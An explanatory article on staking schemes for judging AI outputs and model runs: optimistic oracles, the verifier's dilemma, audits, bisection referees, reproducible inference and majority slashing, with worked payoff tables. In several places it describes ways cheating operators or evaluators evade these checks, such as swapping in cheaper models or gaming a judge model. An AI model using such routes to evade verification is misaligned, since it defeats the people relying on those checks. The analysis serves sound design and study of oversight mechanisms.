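# Staked judgements of AI outputs: how bonds, challenges and majority slashing work, and when they fail

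## What it means to stake money on a judgement of an AI output

Staked judgement is a way to get assessments of AI outputs from evaluators, either people or other AI models, that the buyer has no particular reason to trust. The evaluator locks up money behind a judgement, and anyone who disagrees can lock up money against it. If someone does, an agreed procedure produces a final verdict, and the losing side forfeits part or all of the money it locked up. Programmers developed most of these methods for blockchains, where a program may hold large sums but has no direct access to facts about the outside world, such as who won an election. A system that supplies such programs with facts is called an oracle. Several groups now want to use staked oracles to judge what AI models produce.

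### One patch, from claim to payout

Suppose an AI model writes a patch for a company's billing software. To decide whether to install it, the company posts a question asking whether the patch has a serious defect, defined as one that loses customers' data or exposes it to outsiders. The company offers a reward of 5 for a correct answer and allows two days for objections. An evaluator reads the code, answers "no serious defect" and locks up 100 as a bond, also called a stake or collateral.

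If nobody objects within two days, the system treats the answer as true, the evaluator gets the 100 back plus the 5, and the company installs the patch. A system that accepts a bonded claim unless someone disputes it in time is called an optimistic oracle. According to UMA, an optimistic oracle that settles bets on the prediction market Polymarket, 99.8% of its requests end without a dispute. That figure would include any wrong answer that nobody read.

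Now suppose a second engineer notices that the patch writes customer records to a log file anyone can open. She becomes a challenger by locking up 100 units of her own on the claim that the evaluator is wrong. Her challenge sends the question to the resolver, which gives the final verdict in a dispute. A resolver can be a computation, a vote, a jury or an AI model. Here it is a vote open to everyone who holds a stake in the system, and a simple majority of the stake decides. (Some systems draw a few jurors at random for each case.) Each voter first publishes a sealed vote and opens it later, a procedure called commit-reveal, so that nobody can copy anybody else. When the votes are opened, voters holding 700 units of stake have chosen "serious defect" and voters holding 300 have chosen "no serious defect".

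The evaluator loses the 100. The challenger gets her 100 back plus half of the evaluator's bond, following UMA's rule for successful disputers, and the system keeps the other 50. If the vote had gone against her, she would have lost her 100. Voters can lose money too. If the penalty for voting with the minority is 1%, the voters who held the 300 units lose 3, which go to the voters who held the 700. Slashing is taking all or part of a bond under a fixed rule, and majority slashing is doing this to voters because they disagreed with the final majority.

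All of these payments depend on the vote. If the 700 units had been cast for "no serious defect", the challenger would have lost her money even though customer records were still being written to an open log file.

### Claims that a machine, a calendar or a person can settle

Not every dispute has to end in a vote of that sort. It depends on the claim.

Some claims can be checked by recomputation. If someone claims that a particular model wrote a patch, anyone with the same model and prompt can run it again and compare the text. This is difficult because a model can give two different answers to the same request. The result of adding rounded numbers depends on the order of the additions, which varies on a modern graphics processor with how the chip schedules its work. *EigenAI* (Alves, Stephens and colleagues, 2026) removes this variation by fixing the type of chip, the software versions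 and the random seed, so that an honest re-run gives the same output byte for byte. The operator who ran the model posts a stake and a signed receipt. After a formal challenge, a committee of verifiers re-runs the request, and each votes on whether the bytes match. If fewer than two thirds vote yes, the operator loses stake.

So even this scheme depends on a vote, and Alves and colleagues assume that honest verifiers hold at least two thirds of the stake. One honest verifier can notice a fraud but cannot punish it alone, and under the two-thirds rule a dishonest bloc of just over a third of the committee could get an honest operator slashed. Voters can do their job without any opinion about software, as long as they have a working copy of the machine. But their verdict only establishes which model produced the patch, since a faithful re-run of a bad patch gives the same bad patch.

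What belongs to this class can change. Eigen Labs, where Alves and colleagues work, had listed failure to run a specific piece of AI code as a fault that outside observers can agree on but that is hard to penalise automatically. Deterministic inference removes most of that difficulty.

Other claims can be settled by waiting, such as "The patch will leak no customer data within a year." The advantage is that nobody has to judge the code. But the evaluator's bond sits idle for a year, and the company wanted to know today. And although a leak would reveal a defect, a year without one doesn't prove the patch is sound, since there may be a hole that no attacker happened to find.

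Someone must also report what happened. Buterin (2014) argues in *SchellingCoin* that no cryptographic method can tell whether the temperature in Berlin is 11 degrees or 17, so people must judge either the temperature itself or which thermometers to trust. *Credibly Neutral AI Oracles*, a post by the decentralised AI company Gensyn, describes a betting market on the temperature in Paris that settled in April 2026 on the reading of a single airport sensor. The reading contradicted every other weather source in the city, one trader won over $21,000, and the authorities are looking into whether somebody tampered with the sensor.

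The remaining claims can be settled only by judgement. Suppose an AI model summarises a long report on a dispute between a landlord and some tenants. Every sentence of the summary is accurate, but it leaves out the tenants' best argument. Neither running the model again nor waiting a year would settle whether the summary is fair, so somebody has to read the report and the summary and decide. The evaluator's bond has to go to one party or another, but the program that holds it can only carry out instructions. Schuh (2026) describes a similar case in *Accord*, where no program can decide by itself whether a freelancer met a milestone. The designer therefore has to name a resolver who can judge.

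Every candidate for resolver has drawbacks. Eigen Labs objects to majority slashing because a dishonest majority can use it to punish an honest minority, and to a standing committee because a malicious committee can do the same. Judgement also takes money and time. In Schuh's worked example, three jurors settle a dispute over 2,000 dollars' worth of digital currency in about four days, for a fee of 15. The fee is low for a contested contract, but judging every chatbot answer this way would be impractical, which is one reason optimistic systems send only disputed claims to a resolver.

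A deeper problem is that there may be no correct answer about whether the summary is fair. Eigen Labs designs its proposal around tasks on which any two reasonable and observant people would agree about whether the worker had failed. A report that one bitcoin costs one dollar easily meets this standard, but the fairness of a summary often doesn't. Gensyn raises the same problem with questions such as whether a comment was objective or a business decision negligent, where it is unclear whose judgement defines the right answer. The ground truth of a claim is the correct answer as one would establish it independently of the evaluators. If careful readers still disagree about the summary after reading everything, there may be no ground truth for the vote to find. Voting can still be a good way to settle the dispute, but it is then a poor basis for saying that the losing voters were wrong and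 deserved to lose money.

Making the question more specific helps up to a point. Any reader can check whether a summary mentions the tenants' complaint about the heating, but that is no longer the question the buyer had. Buterin noticed the same tradeoff with prices. Asking for "the last asking price on a named exchange at a named minute" leaves voters little to argue about, but makes the result depend entirely on that exchange.

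The patch raises questions of each kind. A machine can re-run its tests, a year of use may reveal a leak, and someone has to judge whether an exposed log file on an internal server counts as exposure "to outsiders". Much of the AI work that people would pay to have checked is probably mixed in this way, and disputes will tend to be about the part that needs judgement.

### What an honest majority has to be

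The usual argument that a vote will find the open log file rests on Schelling points. A Schelling point is the answer people choose, without talking, because each expects the others to choose it. In Buterin's illustration, two prisoners in separate rooms get the same list of eight numbers and go free if they pick the same one. Most people pick 100000 because it stands out. Buterin argued that for factual questions the truth stands out in the same way. A voter who wants to match the others but cannot talk to them does best to report what happened, because voters would have to coordinate to tell the same lie.

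The argument depends on an assumption about the voters, which designers normally state as an honest majority of the stake. Schuh separates honesty, by which he means taking no bribe and voting one's belief, from competence, the probability that the belief is correct. His notion of honesty combines two conditions, because a voter whom nobody has bribed can still vote against what she believes. The full assumption is therefore that most of the voting stake belongs to voters who are unbribed, sincere (they vote as their evidence indicates) and competent (they are right more often than wrong). The assumption can fail on any one of these conditions while the other two hold.

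The vendor of the AI model stands to win a contract worth 50,000 if the verdict is "no serious defect". It needs to turn 201 of the 700 units that would have voted against it, so it offers their holders a payment. These voters have read the code and know about the log file, but they take the money. A bribe may not be necessary, since a voter who owns shares in the vendor already has the same incentive. According to Gensyn, a Wall Street Journal investigation in May 2026 found more than 300 disputes over the past year in which a voter on UMA held an open position in the disputed market. An open position does not prove that a vote was corrupt, but it means we cannot assume the voters are disinterested. *The P + epsilon Attack* (Buterin, 2015) had already called reliance on honest behaviour in such games a "new and untested" security assumption.

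Voters can have a reason to vote insincerely even when no outside money is involved. Suppose a voter finds evidence of a serious defect in the log file, but suspects that most of the others ran the tests, saw them pass and will vote "no serious defect". The slashing rule rewards votes that match the majority, so she votes "no serious defect" too. If enough voters reason as she does, the patch passes even though most of them know what is wrong with it. *SoK*, a survey of decentralised prediction markets (Rahman, Al-Chami and Clark, 2025), makes the general point that rational voters have an incentive to agree with the majority, which need not mean reporting the truth. A large holder can make this worse by announcing a false answer before the vote. Buterin thought that someone with 49% of the votes could carry the rest along this way, because they would fear being left in the minority.

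Then there are voters who take no money, vote exactly what they believe, and miss the log file because they do not read code well. Here there is some simple mathematics. Let p be the probability that a single voter is right, and suppose that N voters (an odd number, with one vote each) err independently of one another. The probability that the majority is right is

P(N, p) = Σ C(N, k) · p^k · (1 − p)^(N − k), summed over k from (N + 1)/2 to N,

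where C(N, k) is the number of ways to choose k voters out of N. This is the Condorcet jury formula, which Schuh applies to panels of 3 to 31 jurors. With p = 0.6, three voters reach the right verdict about 65% of the time and thirty-one voters about 87%. With p = 0.4 the figures are 35% and 13%. Adding voters helps only if the typical voter is better than a coin, and for a subtle defect in unfamiliar code that is not obvious. Independence is doubtful as well. If all thirty-one voters paste the patch into the same AI model and vote as it advises, their votes carry roughly the information of one.

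These failures should be kept apart because a fix for one can leave another unchanged or make it worse. Larger stakes with larger penalties make the vendor's bribe more expensive, but they don't teach voters to read code, and they give the voter who found the log file more reason to keep quiet about it. Sealed ballots stop her from copying other votes but not from guessing them. Schuh, who writes that "no mechanism whatsoever creates competence", lets a court admit only jurors with a credential, such as a professional licence. The credential bears on a juror's competence but not directly on whether the juror will take a bribe.

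### Where the design comes from

The economist Thomas Schelling described focal points, the solutions people settle on without communicating. Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the Ethereum blockchain, turned the idea into a voting scheme in a 2014 post on SchellingCoin. In the same post he suggested deposits, harsh penalties and a right for anyone to redo the work and call for a check. In *Augur*, Peterson, Krug and colleagues (2015) built a prediction market whose token holders stake on the outcome they observed and post growing bonds to dispute a reported outcome. Kleros replaced the general vote with randomly drawn juries and, by Schuh's count, has settled more than 1,000 disputes since 2019. UMA kept the general vote but holds one only when somebody disputes a bonded answer. Proposals from 2025 and 2026 apply these mechanisms to AI. *Benchmarking is Broken* (Wohnig, Cheng and colleagues,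 2025) proposes that reviewers of AI benchmark tests post collateral and lose it if they systematically deviate from the consensus. *MAGNET* (2026) describes bonded notaries who rule on challenges to evaluation results and training data. Gensyn would let an AI model give the first answer and allow a staked supermajority to overturn it.

Much of this recent work is still at an early stage. Wohnig and colleagues present collateral as part of an "ideal workflow" for their prototype, and in *MAGNET* the use of evaluator consensus to protect against tampering has yet to be validated on the main network. Evidence of how staked voters behave when a verdict moves large sums comes mostly from prediction markets, where voters more often judge questions such as whether a politician wore a suit than whether a software patch works.

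## Bonded claims and the people who check them

Suppose the evaluator of the billing patch knows about the open log file and is thinking of answering "no serious defect" anyway. He has 100 at stake, but he loses it only if somebody else reads the code and objects. So the bond protects the company only if other people have a reason to check.

### When a lie loses money

Let G be what the evaluator gains if a false claim goes through, S what he loses if someone challenges it, and π the probability that someone does. Set the payoff from honest work at zero, so that G and S measure how much better or worse he does by lying. Assume also that the resolver always reaches the right verdict. A lie then earns G with probability 1 − π and costs S with probability π, so lying does not pay when

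(1 − π)G < πS, or equivalently π > G/(G + S).

With G = 20 and S = 100, the threshold is one in six. Alves and colleagues state the condition in the first of these forms for operators who run AI models. A figure caption in the same paper gives the threshold as G/S, which would be one in five here. That version is correct if the liar keeps his gain even when caught. Shang, Yu and Chen (2026) make that assumption in *Repeated-Game Security for Restaking-Based Verifiable Inference* because the services they model pay on delivery, before any audit.

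Alves and colleagues conclude that cheating loses money at any reasonable challenge probability, π. But they take π as given, when it depends on whether other people find checking worth their while.

### Why checking dries up

Suppose a check costs c = 5 and a successful challenge earns R = 50, half of the evaluator's bond. If a share q of claims is false, checking a patch earns qR − c on average, so it is profitable only when q is above c/R = 0.1.

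If no evaluator ever lies, reading costs 5 and finds nothing, so challengers stop reading. Once they have stopped, a lie earns 20 at no risk, so evaluators start lying, and then reading pays again. The two sides are in balance only when each is indifferent between its options:

π = G/(G + S) = 20/120, or one claim in six checked,

q = c/R = 5/50, or 10% of claims false.

Game theorists call this a mixed equilibrium, and blockchain developers call the problem behind it the verifier's dilemma. How often people check depends on the evaluator's gains and losses, while how often evaluators lie depends on the checker's costs and rewards. A larger bond therefore leads people to check less often, and it doesn't reduce lying unless it also raises the checker's reward.

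| Bond S | Reward R | Claims checked | Claims false | Claims disputed | False claims accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50 | 16.7% | 10% | 1.7% | 8.3% |
| 1,000 | 50 | 2.0% | 10% | 0.2% | 9.8% |
| 1,000 | 500 | 2.0% | 1% | 0.02% | 0.98% |

When the bond rises tenfold but the reward stays at 50, checkers check less often. The share of false claims stays the same, and slightly more of them get through. The share falls only when the challenger's reward rises with the bond, as in the last row.

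The second row also shows how little a low dispute rate proves. UMA's figure of 99.8% undisputed requests would fit a system in which almost everyone is honest, but it would equally fit this one, in which a tenth of the claims are false. (Nothing here suggests that UMA is in the second situation, only that the dispute rate cannot rule it out.)

*opML* (Conway, So and colleagues, 2024), a proposal for running AI models under blockchain supervision, presents a slightly richer version that includes the effort a cheat saves. If honest reading costs the evaluator 5, checkers have to look at 25/120 of claims, about 21%, to keep him indifferent between reading honestly and cheating. This version also includes a loss L to the checker when a false claim goes through, which changes the share of false claims to c/(R + L). If the billing company does its own checking and a bad patch would cost it 200,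 that share falls from 10% to 2%.

So the best checker is whoever a mistake would hurt. Here that is the company, but it offered a reward of 5 to avoid having to read the patch. Teutsch and Reitwießner (2017), in *A scalable verification solution for blockchains*, add that people may rely on a result long after it was accepted, even though they had no chance to send a checker of their own beforehand.

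### Giving people a reason to look

Tying the reward to the slash is the cheapest remedy, but it has limits. A liar who expects a challenge can challenge himself first from a second account. He would lose nothing if the challenger received the whole bond, so the system has to keep or destroy part of it. Under UMA's rule, which gives the challenger half, a liar who posts a bond of 100 and challenges himself in time loses 50 instead of 100. Large bonds also deter honest evaluators. Someone who locks up 1,000 to earn 5 will only break even, on average, if the chance of losing the bond to a mistaken verdict is 0.5%. Sharing the slashed stake with verifiers can also give them a reason to convict. In the scheme of Alves and colleagues, part of it goes to the verifiers who voted, and on the formula as written they earn that part only when they convict.

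**Planted errors.** Teutsch and Reitwießner's system, TrueBit, lets people buy computation from strangers. Teutsch and Reitwießner reject a flat fee for checking, because a checker can collect it without looking. A bounty for finding errors attracts checkers only while they expect errors. TrueBit therefore plants errors, on average in one task out of a thousand. The person who does the task, picked by lottery, prepares a correct answer and an incorrect one. When a planted error is due, that person is paid for publishing the incorrect answer and penalised for publishing the correct one. A checker who reports the error wins a jackpot. Checkers cannot tell in advance which tasks have planted errors, so they have a reason to examine all of them even if nobody cheats.

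Jackpots are expensive. If a check costs 5 and one task in a thousand hides a jackpot, the jackpot has to average at least 5,000. TrueBit caps a jackpot at a third of the prize fund, so the fund would have to hold at least 15,000. Teutsch and Reitwießner estimate that buyers would pay a verification tax of 500% to 5,000% of the cost of the task. Jackpots also invite fraud. Someone could post a deposit of 10, submit a bogus answer and report it from a second account to collect an expected jackpot of 1,000, so deposits have to exceed the expected jackpot.

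Judged work poses a further difficulty, because whoever plants an error must already know that it is one. This is easy with a computation, where changing the output is enough. With the billing patch, somebody would have to write a data leak into it, and checkers might get better at spotting the kind of leak people plant but not subtle ones. With the summary of the tenants' dispute, voters may not even agree that the planted version is unfair.

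Conway and colleagues borrow a different device, the attention challenge. The claimant first publishes a hash of the result combined with his own address. (A hash is a short fingerprint of data that changes if the data change and does not reveal them.) Each checker combines the result with her own address in the same way, and if her hash falls below a set threshold, she must respond or pay a penalty. She has to work out the result to know whether she must respond. Checking is therefore her best choice whenever the chance of having to respond, times the penalty, exceeds the cost of the check. In their example, a model run costs $0.001, the chance is 0.1% and the penalty is $1, so the expected penalty just equals the cost of the check. The arrangement adds about $0.002 per request. It is much less useful for a yes-or-no judgement, because a lazy checker can assume that the answer is "no serious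 defect" and, at the rates in the first row of the table, be right nine times in ten.

*A Predictable Incentive Mechanism for TrueBit* (2018) drops jackpots and instead has several chosen solvers each submit an answer. If the answers differ, a dispute follows. Nobody can skip the work by staying silent, but several people now do the same job.

**Random audits.** A program can also fix the checking rate π by picking claims at random and sending them to the resolver. A larger bond then deters lying again, because the checking rate no longer falls in response. At an audit rate of 5%, a bond above 380 deters a lie that would gain 20. *TAO* (2025), a scheme for verifying neural networks, combines audits by a sampled committee with voluntary challenges, in which both sides post deposits. *A Compute Center Anyone Can Join* (Lin and Zhang, 2026) uses a worker's unsettled pay as collateral, and a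 confirmed cheat forfeits all of it. In its simplified model, busier workers have more unsettled pay to lose, so the number of audits needed per worker per day stays constant however much the worker produces. The audited share of work can therefore fall as the network grows.

Somebody has to pay for the audits. If a jury charges 15, auditing one claim in six costs 2.50 per claim, half of what the evaluator earns. (Using audits to settle a betting market is a separate idea, which comes up later with prediction markets.)

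Audits also expose the assumption that the resolver is always right. Suppose an audit catches a false claim with probability d and wrongly flags a true one with probability f. An honest evaluator now expects to lose πfS, and lying fails to pay only when

π > G/(dG + (d − f)S).

With d = 0.9 and f = 0.1, the required audit rate rises from 17% to about 20%, and an honest evaluator loses about 2 of his reward of 5 to mistaken verdicts. With d = 0.6 and f = 0.4, the required audit rate is 62.5%. If the auditor flags true claims as often as false ones, no bond of any size works. Lin and Zhang reach a similar conclusion in their model, where whether the mechanism works depends only on the ratio of these two flagging rates. For a byte-by-byte comparison, f can be close to zero. For a question such as whether a summary is fair, f is unknown and may not be small.

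**Partial penalties.** So far, S has been the whole loss from one detected lie. Some systems take only a fraction of the stake each time and let the remainder back new claims. With a 20% penalty, an operator who has staked 100 loses 20 for the first detected lie, 16 for the second and 12.8 for the third, but each lie still brings in as much as the first. A penalty just large enough to deter the first lie will therefore not deter a long run of lies.

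Shang and colleagues calculate that, to deter cheating, the expected penalty for a first lie must be at least 1 + δa/(1 − δ) times the gain, where a is the audit rate times the fraction slashed and δ is, roughly, the probability that the operator is still in the system a day later. With 1% audits, 20% penalties and δ = 0.95, the penalty need only be 3.8% larger than the gain. They estimate that permanent cheating would earn an operator 5.4% to 8.2% more than honesty on EigenAI, and 2.6% to 3.9% more on *VeriLLM* (2025), a similar scheme. These estimates come from a model rather than from observed cheating. The model assumes that the stake only just passes the one-round test, and the gain is inferred from price differences between AI models. However, the exit rates they report, 0.5% to 1.5% of operators a day, imply a δ of about 0.985 to 0.995, which is higher than the range they use. At δ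 = 0.99, the required margin is about 20%.

Taking the whole stake at the first offence closes the gap, but one mistaken audit then ruins an honest operator. Shang and colleagues prefer auditing more often after suspicious signals, raising penalties for operators with bad records, and keeping stakes liable for some time after an operator leaves.

Reality.eth, an oracle on Ethereum, lets anyone replace an answer by posting at least double the previous bond. Each replacement restarts a countdown. When the countdown ends, the last answer stands, and those who backed it collect from those who backed other answers. Augur's disputes also use growing bonds. The first bond can be small, which helps honest evaluators who have little capital. A liar who wants to keep a false answer in place has to keep posting larger bonds, which anyone who corrects him can win.

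Doubling the bond with each counter-claim causes delay and favours the rich. If the first bond is 100, the fifth counter-claim requires 3,200 and the tenth 102,400. With two days allowed for each reply, ten counter-claims can take about three weeks. A challenger who is right but cannot fund the next doubling loses unless others join her or the system offers a final appeal to an arbitrator or, as in some courts, a larger jury. Rising bonds also don't help with the first step, because someone still has to spend 5 to read a patch that is probably fine.

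### Settling a dispute by re-running one step

For the claim that a particular model wrote the patch, the resolver can be a computation. A cryptographic proof that the model ran correctly would make bonds unnecessary, but *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) estimates that producing one takes 10,000 times as much computation as the run, or more. Their system, built at Gensyn, uses refereed delegation, a less computationally demanding method that Canetti, Riva and Rothblum developed for ordinary programs.

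Suppose two providers run the same computation of 1,000 steps from the same starting point and report different results. Each publishes a hash of the computer's state after step 500. If the hashes match, the providers first diverged in the second half; if not, in the first. They then compare hashes at the middle of that half, and so on. After ten rounds they have isolated a single step on which they agree about the input and disagree about the output. The referee runs that step and sees who is wrong. A provider who fails to answer in time loses. Because each round halves the number of steps in dispute, a computation of a billion steps takes only 30 rounds.

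opML carries this down to a single processor instruction, small enough for Ethereum itself to execute. Doing so directly would mean running the whole AI model on a slow simulated processor with at most 4 gigabytes of memory, when a model with seven billion parameters can take up 26. Conway and colleagues therefore split the search. The parties first use ordinary fast hardware to find the part of the network where they diverge, and only then break that part into instructions.

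Verde covers training models as well as using them. Its providers save up to about 100 checkpoints at a time and send a hash of each, and the referee picks the first mismatch. The providers then re-run the stretch of training that ends there, with more closely spaced checkpoints, and repeat this until they reach a single training step. They repeat less than 6% of the training with 20 checkpoints per level and about 1% with 100, but the larger number increases storage for a model with eight billion parameters from a few hundred gigabytes to a few terabytes.

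Within the disputed step, the referee compares the providers' hashes for each operator, such as one matrix multiplication, and finds the first operator where they differ. If the providers disagree about which operator belongs there, the referee settles it by checking the client's specification. If they disagree about an input, the referee asks for proof that the input matches an earlier state both had accepted. The referee has to compute something only if they disagree about the output, and that takes about a hundredth of the resources needed to run the model.

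These schemes are attractive because they need only one honest participant. Verde always accepts an honest provider's output, even if every other provider is lying. Conway and colleagues compare this with majority voting. If each of ten validators is malicious with probability one half, the chance that at least one is honest is 99.9%, whereas a majority vote is close to a coin toss.

That comparison assumes that validators become dishonest independently of one another, and that the honest one bothers to check. The second assumption is open to the verifier's dilemma. Teutsch and Reitwießner think it unrealistic to expect anyone in a large public system to loyally donate computing time, which is why TrueBit needs its jackpots. Arun and colleagues leave open how to pay providers for disputes. They also note that if all the providers are dishonest, the referee exposes all but one and accepts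 the last one's wrong answer. If they all return the same wrong answer, no dispute arises.

Refereed delegation still needs an honest majority. In TrueBit and opML the referee is Ethereum, and its ruling on the final instruction is right only if the network as a whole works correctly. But refereed delegation reduces what the majority must get right from running an entire model to executing one instruction. This is a large improvement because executing one instruction takes no expertise or expensive hardware.

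The procedure can also be slow and compromise privacy. Dishonest validators can start pointless disputes one after another, so opML's guaranteed deadline grows with the number of dishonest validators. *Optimistic TEE-Rollups* (2025) argues that the waiting period rules out applications that need immediate settlement, and that reproducing a run's full record may expose users' prompts.

### When honest machines disagree

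All of this requires two honest providers to get identical results, which on ordinary hardware they often don't. For example, two machines that keep three significant digits can disagree on the sum of 100, 0.4 and 0.4. One adds from the left and gets 100.4, which rounds to 100, and then 100 again. The other adds the two small numbers first and gets 0.8, and then 100.8, which rounds to 101. Both followed the instructions, but a bisection would lead the referee to this addition, and the referee would convict whichever provider's result differed from that of the referee's own machine.

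Verde uses RepOps, a library of reproducible operators that fixes the order of additions on every chip. The entries of a matrix product can still be computed in parallel, but the terms in each entry are always added in the same order. With RepOps, inference for a Llama model with one billion parameters took 58% longer than with standard software on a powerful A100 chip and 218% longer on a weaker T4. The version Arun and colleagues tested worked only at one level of numerical precision and on one graphics processor at a time. opML instead uses fixed-point numbers, which slightly reduce accuracy, and software that imitates floating-point arithmetic identically on every machine.

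Alves and colleagues gave up portability and got much lower overheads. With the chip type and software fixed, repeated runs on separate H100 machines always matched, and inference took only about 1.8% longer. The two teams used different baselines, so their overheads are not strictly comparable. Runs on an A100 never matched runs on an H100, so verifiers need the same type of chip as the operator, and fewer people can check.

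The alternative is to accept small differences. *TAO* sets an acceptable range for each operator in the network and narrows a dispute to one operator whose result falls outside it. With any tolerance, a provider can deviate slightly without being caught, for example by running an approximation that needs slightly less compute. Checking operator by operator leaves less room for this than comparing only the final outputs.

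*VeriLLM* also accepts results within a set distance of one another, but has sampled verifiers vote on them. Its proof that honest results will probably pass and dishonest ones will probably fail requires each verifier to be honest with a probability above 1/(2(1 − μ)²), where μ is an upper bound on how often honest results fall outside the tolerance. If μ is 1%, honest verifiers must make up just over 51% of the pool, and if it is 10%, about 62%. Verifiers who disagree with the accepted outcome lose stake, so majority slashing returns when results can't be reproduced exactly, even if the question is which program somebody ran.

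The method in *Trust, but Verify* (Yuan, Campoy and colleagues, 2025) relies still more directly on the crowd. On the Gaia network, validators put the same questions to many machines that should be running the same model, convert the answers into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and flag the outliers. In a test with three models, 20 questions and 25 repetitions of each, the average distance between two models' answers was 32 to 65 times the scatter within a model. That ratio is inflated because, by the paper's own formulas, the distance adds up differences over all 1,536 numbers in a list, while the scatter is an average per number. When both are measured the same way, the distance is roughly 0.8 to 1.7 times the scatter of single answers. Averaging 25 answers raises this to perhaps four to eight times, which may still be enough to tell these models apart. But the method flags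 whichever machines differ from the rest, so if most of the network quietly switched to a cheaper model, it would flag the machines still running the correct one.

### A referee or a committee

EigenAI's runs can be reproduced exactly, but its committee still decides disputes. Committee members decrypt the prompts inside secure hardware, repeat the run and vote on the result. Ethereum does not re-run anything, and the program that holds the stake receives the result only through these votes. Anyone can first request a light audit, in which a few randomly chosen verifiers repeat the run, but nobody can be slashed on the basis of a light audit alone.

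This avoids the long exchange of hashes and keeps prompts private, but it loses the main benefit of a referee. In opML, one honest challenger can defeat any number of liars by forcing the system to run the disputed instruction, whereas an honest member of EigenAI's committee has only one vote. It takes a dishonest bloc of two thirds to clear an operator who cheated, about twice what it takes to convict an honest one. If such a bloc succeeds, Alves and colleagues' last resort is for the wider community to split off a corrected version of the record, which again depends on enough people agreeing about what happened. Because the runs are reproducible, an outvoted verifier could in principle have a referee settle the disagreement by bisection, though the paper describes no such step.

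Neither arrangement can establish that the output is good. Recomputation comes closest to judging quality when it checks a test score. *Can Blockchains Reliably Train Machine Learning Models?* (Li and Dahmani, 2023) describes a system in which validators score trained models on a client's test data, and anyone can dispute a score and earn a reward by showing that it is wrong. This requires a scoring rule that is deterministic and takes little compute. A machine can then check an evaluator's claim that a model answers 81% of a test correctly, but it can't check whether the test measures what the client needs.

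Some systems skip the computation and have a judge model score the output directly, an approach called Proof of Quality. *Optimistic TEE-Rollups* warns that providers who optimise against a fixed judge will eventually produce nonsense that scores well. The open log file in the billing patch gives no disputed step to re-run, so a vote resolves the dispute. The vote's error rates, d and f in the audit formula, depend on what the voters know and what they stand to lose by saying it.

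## Slashing the minority: when honest voting is the best reply

A voter who finds the open log file in the billing patch may lose money by reporting it. Whether she should expect a loss depends on how the system pays voters and how she thinks the others will vote.

### The payoff rule and its equilibria

In the original SchellingCoin, voters reported a number, such as a price. Buterin proposed rewarding everyone whose answer fell between the 25th and 75th percentiles, with no penalty for the rest. In the yes-or-no version, everyone who votes with the majority earns a reward, and a refinement by Paul Sztorc adds a penalty for everyone else. According to *The Subjectivity / Exploitability Tradeoff* (Buterin, 2015), minority voters lose more the closer the vote is, and at 51 to 49 they lose their whole deposit.

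Schuh writes the basic game with equal gains and losses. A voter with stake h receives

+δh if her vote matches the majority, and −δh if it does not,

where δ is the fraction of her stake at risk. With a stake of 100 and δ at 1%, she gains or loses 1.

By Buterin's focal-point argument, a voter who expects the others to report what they found does best to report what she found.

But suppose each voter expects the others to vote "sound" whatever they find. Then a vote for "sound" gains 1 and a vote for "serious defect" loses 1, so everybody votes "sound" and the expectation comes true. The same would happen if each voter expected the others to vote "serious defect". Both outcomes are Nash equilibria, meaning nobody can do better by changing only her own vote, and neither requires anyone to open the file. The program that pays the voters can't distinguish these outcomes from honest voting.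 Buterin points out that a vote in which 80% honestly report B and 20% lie looks exactly like one in which the truth is A and 80% lie.

Voters will settle on truthful voting only if it is an equilibrium and they expect one another to vote truthfully. The first condition is less likely to hold than Buterin's argument implies.

### One defective patch in ten

Suppose 90% of patches are sound and 10% have a serious defect. Each voter checks the patch privately, and her check is right 80% of the time whether the patch is sound or defective. The voters' errors are independent. Out of 1,000 patches, a voter's check flags, on average, 80 of the 100 defective ones and wrongly flags 180 of the 900 sound ones. So when her check flags a defect, the probability that it is real is 80/260, or about 31%.

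She now has to guess what another voter will say if he reports his own check truthfully. He will report a defect with probability 0.8 if it is real and 0.2 if it is not:

0.31 × 0.8 + 0.69 × 0.2 ≈ 0.38.

If her pay depends on matching him, voting "serious defect" loses her 0.23 on average and voting "sound" gains her 0.23. If a large electorate votes truthfully, its majority will almost always be right, so the chance that it votes "serious defect" is about 31%, her own estimate of the chance that there is one. Her expected loss from reporting what she saw then rises to 0.38.

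Larger penalties don't make it worthwhile to report a defect that the majority is likely to miss. Let g be the gain for matching the majority, l the loss for missing it, and q the chance that the majority votes "serious defect". The expected payoff from voting "serious defect" exceeds that from voting "sound" by (2q − 1)(g + l), which is positive only if q is above one half. When q is 0.31, raising l increases the expected loss from reporting the defect instead of voting "sound".

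A voter whose check finds nothing expects a truthful peer to agree with her 78% of the time, so she votes "sound" too. Every vote is now "sound", so nobody loses any stake. The company gets the right answer on nine patches in ten, the same as if it had installed every patch without checking.

Together, the voters' checks gave strong evidence about whether a patch had a defect. The odds of a defect start at one to nine, and each flag multiplies them by four, so two voters who both saw a defect and compared notes would put its probability at 64%, and three would put it at 88%. If 31 voters reported what their checks found, the majority would be wrong less than once in 10,000 patches. People may not notice how much evidence they are discarding. In *Failing to correctly aggregate signals*, Piccione and Rubinstein find that individuals fail to see that two weak signals of a rare event together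 make strong evidence.

A voter whose check found a defect puts the chance of a real one at only 31%, so she still thinks the patch is probably sound. Beccuti and Schneider (2026), in *Rewarding Informed Voting in PoS Governance*, study paid representatives who vote on blockchain proposals, and they call a vote sincere if it backs the answer the voter thinks likelier. Everyone in this example is sincere by that definition, and nobody took a bribe. In their model, a sincere vote follows the voter's private signal only if the signal's accuracy exceeds the prior probability of the likelier answer. Here the accuracy is 80% and the prior is 90%, so a sincere voter votes that the patch is sound even if her check found a defect. If the company instead asked "Did your check find a defect?", she could answer "yes" and still believe the patch is sound. But if it still paid for agreement, she would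 do better to answer "no".

When checks are equally reliable on sound and defective patches, the same condition determines whether truthful reporting is an equilibrium, regardless of the number of voters. The condition is that voters are wrong less often than defects occur.

| Patches with a defect | Accuracy of a check | Defect is real, given one flag | Truthful peer also reports it | Is truthful voting an equilibrium? |
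|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 80% | 31% | 38% | No |
| 10% | 90% | 50% | 50% | Borderline |
| 10% | 95% | 68% | 66% | Yes |
| 30% | 80% | 63% | 58% | Yes |
| 50% | 60% | 60% | 52% | Yes |
| 1% | 95% | 16% | 19% | No |

The rarer a fault is, the more accurate voters' checks must be for honest voting to be the best reply. Mediocre voters can honestly report common faults, but if only one patch in a hundred is defective, checks must be right more than 99% of the time. Even very good voters who fall short of that have to withhold reports of the defects they find.

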